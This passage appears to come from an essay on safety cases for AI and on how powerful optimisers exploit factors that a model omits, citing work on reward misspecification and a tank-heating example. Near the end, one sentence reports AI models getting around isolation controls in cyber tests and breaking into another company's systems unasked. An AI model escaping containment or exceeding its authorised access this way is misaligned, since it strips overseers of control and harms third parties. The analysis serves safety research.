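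Six people working part-time, with little help from the company, found several things that the case had left out or not made clear. This is encouraging about review but less so about the case. It is reasonable to expect that a second group would find more.

OpenAI took up the idea for training as well as deployment. Its September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new kinds of complexity emerge as AI becomes more capable. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines ask a member of another team to look for holes in the argument and write a dissenting report, to which the training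 team has to respond. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. If somebody discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

If no list of dangers can be final, one would want a duty to look for objections and a way to stop, but these work only if people use them in earnest. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably doubts that developers include because they are easy to answer. It recommends recording the reasons and assumptions behind each defeater, especially when somebody dismisses it, so that others can check the reasoning and reopen the question if circumstances change.

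### Systems that search for what the model omits

Much of the evidence that a model is adequate comes from engineers having ignored some factor for years without anything going wrong. That evidence is weaker when the system being modelled is a powerful optimiser, which tries many possible plans and keeps whichever scores best.

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which a program evolved electronic circuits, keeping those that came closest to producing a steady oscillation. One of the successful circuits was a crude radio rather than an oscillator, and it was picking up a signal from a nearby computer. Nobody designing an oscillator would have listed the computer as relevant, and for an ordinary design they would have been right. The search found the connection because it tried a great many circuits and scored them on their output, however they produced it.

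Suppose one plan in 100,000 scores better because of something the model leaves out. A system that tries ten random plans on each mission and keeps the best has a 97% chance of completing 300 missions without finding such a plan. Its successor tries 100,000 plans on each mission and finds at least one such plan on 63% of missions. The first system's clean record was genuine, but it resulted from trying so few plans.

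| Plans tried on each mission | Chance of finding one that uses the omission |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

To exploit an omission in the model, the system has to be able to tell which plans score better, either by trying them in the real world or because it has more information than the people who wrote the model. It doesn't have to recognise that it is exploiting an omission. The weak links that Simon found between the parts of many systems may also stay weak only while nothing exploits them. Simple heuristics likewise benefit when nobody manipulates the cues they use. For example, having a football team can be used as a cue that a city is large, and cities don't acquire teams in order to look bigger.

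Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell expressed the worry mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources, but tells a system to maximise only some of them. The system takes resources from the things the person left out. The paper gives the conditions under which continued optimisation eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off.

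A small example shows the mechanism, though the harm in it is limited. A factory has 10 units of effort to divide between output and clean air. The owner's satisfaction is the square root of the effort spent on output plus the square root of the effort spent on clean air. The owner tells an AI to increase output and doesn't mention clean air.

| Effort on output | Effort on clean air | Owner's satisfaction |
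|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the owner is pleased, because the factory had been neglecting output. Anyone who judged the instruction by its early results would conclude that leaving clean air out of it was safe.

Later work made the problem look more general but also suggested remedies. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose any policy, including random mixtures, some change of policy will raise its score on the stated objective while making the result worse by the true one. The only exceptions are when the two objectives rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally. The proof establishes that such a change exists, but not that a particular system will find it. In 2023 Jacek Karwowski and colleagues proved that a system can avoid the loss by stopping its optimisation early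 enough. Knowing when to stop requires a limit on how far the stated objective differs from the true one, and that limit is another claim about what has been left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already found that people do better if they can keep correcting the objective.

This worry has arisen in practice. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of another company's systems, which nobody had told them to attack.

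An optimiser will not necessarily exploit every omission. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the system neglects clean air because doing so frees resources for output. If releasing the vapour did nothing for production, an AI running the tank would have no particular reason to release more or less of it.

Optimisation also can't break a limit that holds whatever the AI does. If the heater physically can't add more than 7 degrees between readings, no heating schedule will make it add 8. The limit of 2 degrees on disturbances is more vulnerable, because it came from a year when nothing was pushing disturbances above it. If the AI scores better when the tank is hotter, and can also open a steam valve in the next room, that year's readings are poor evidence about what the AI will do. The designer could lock the valve, but would first have to realise that it could affect the tank's temperature.
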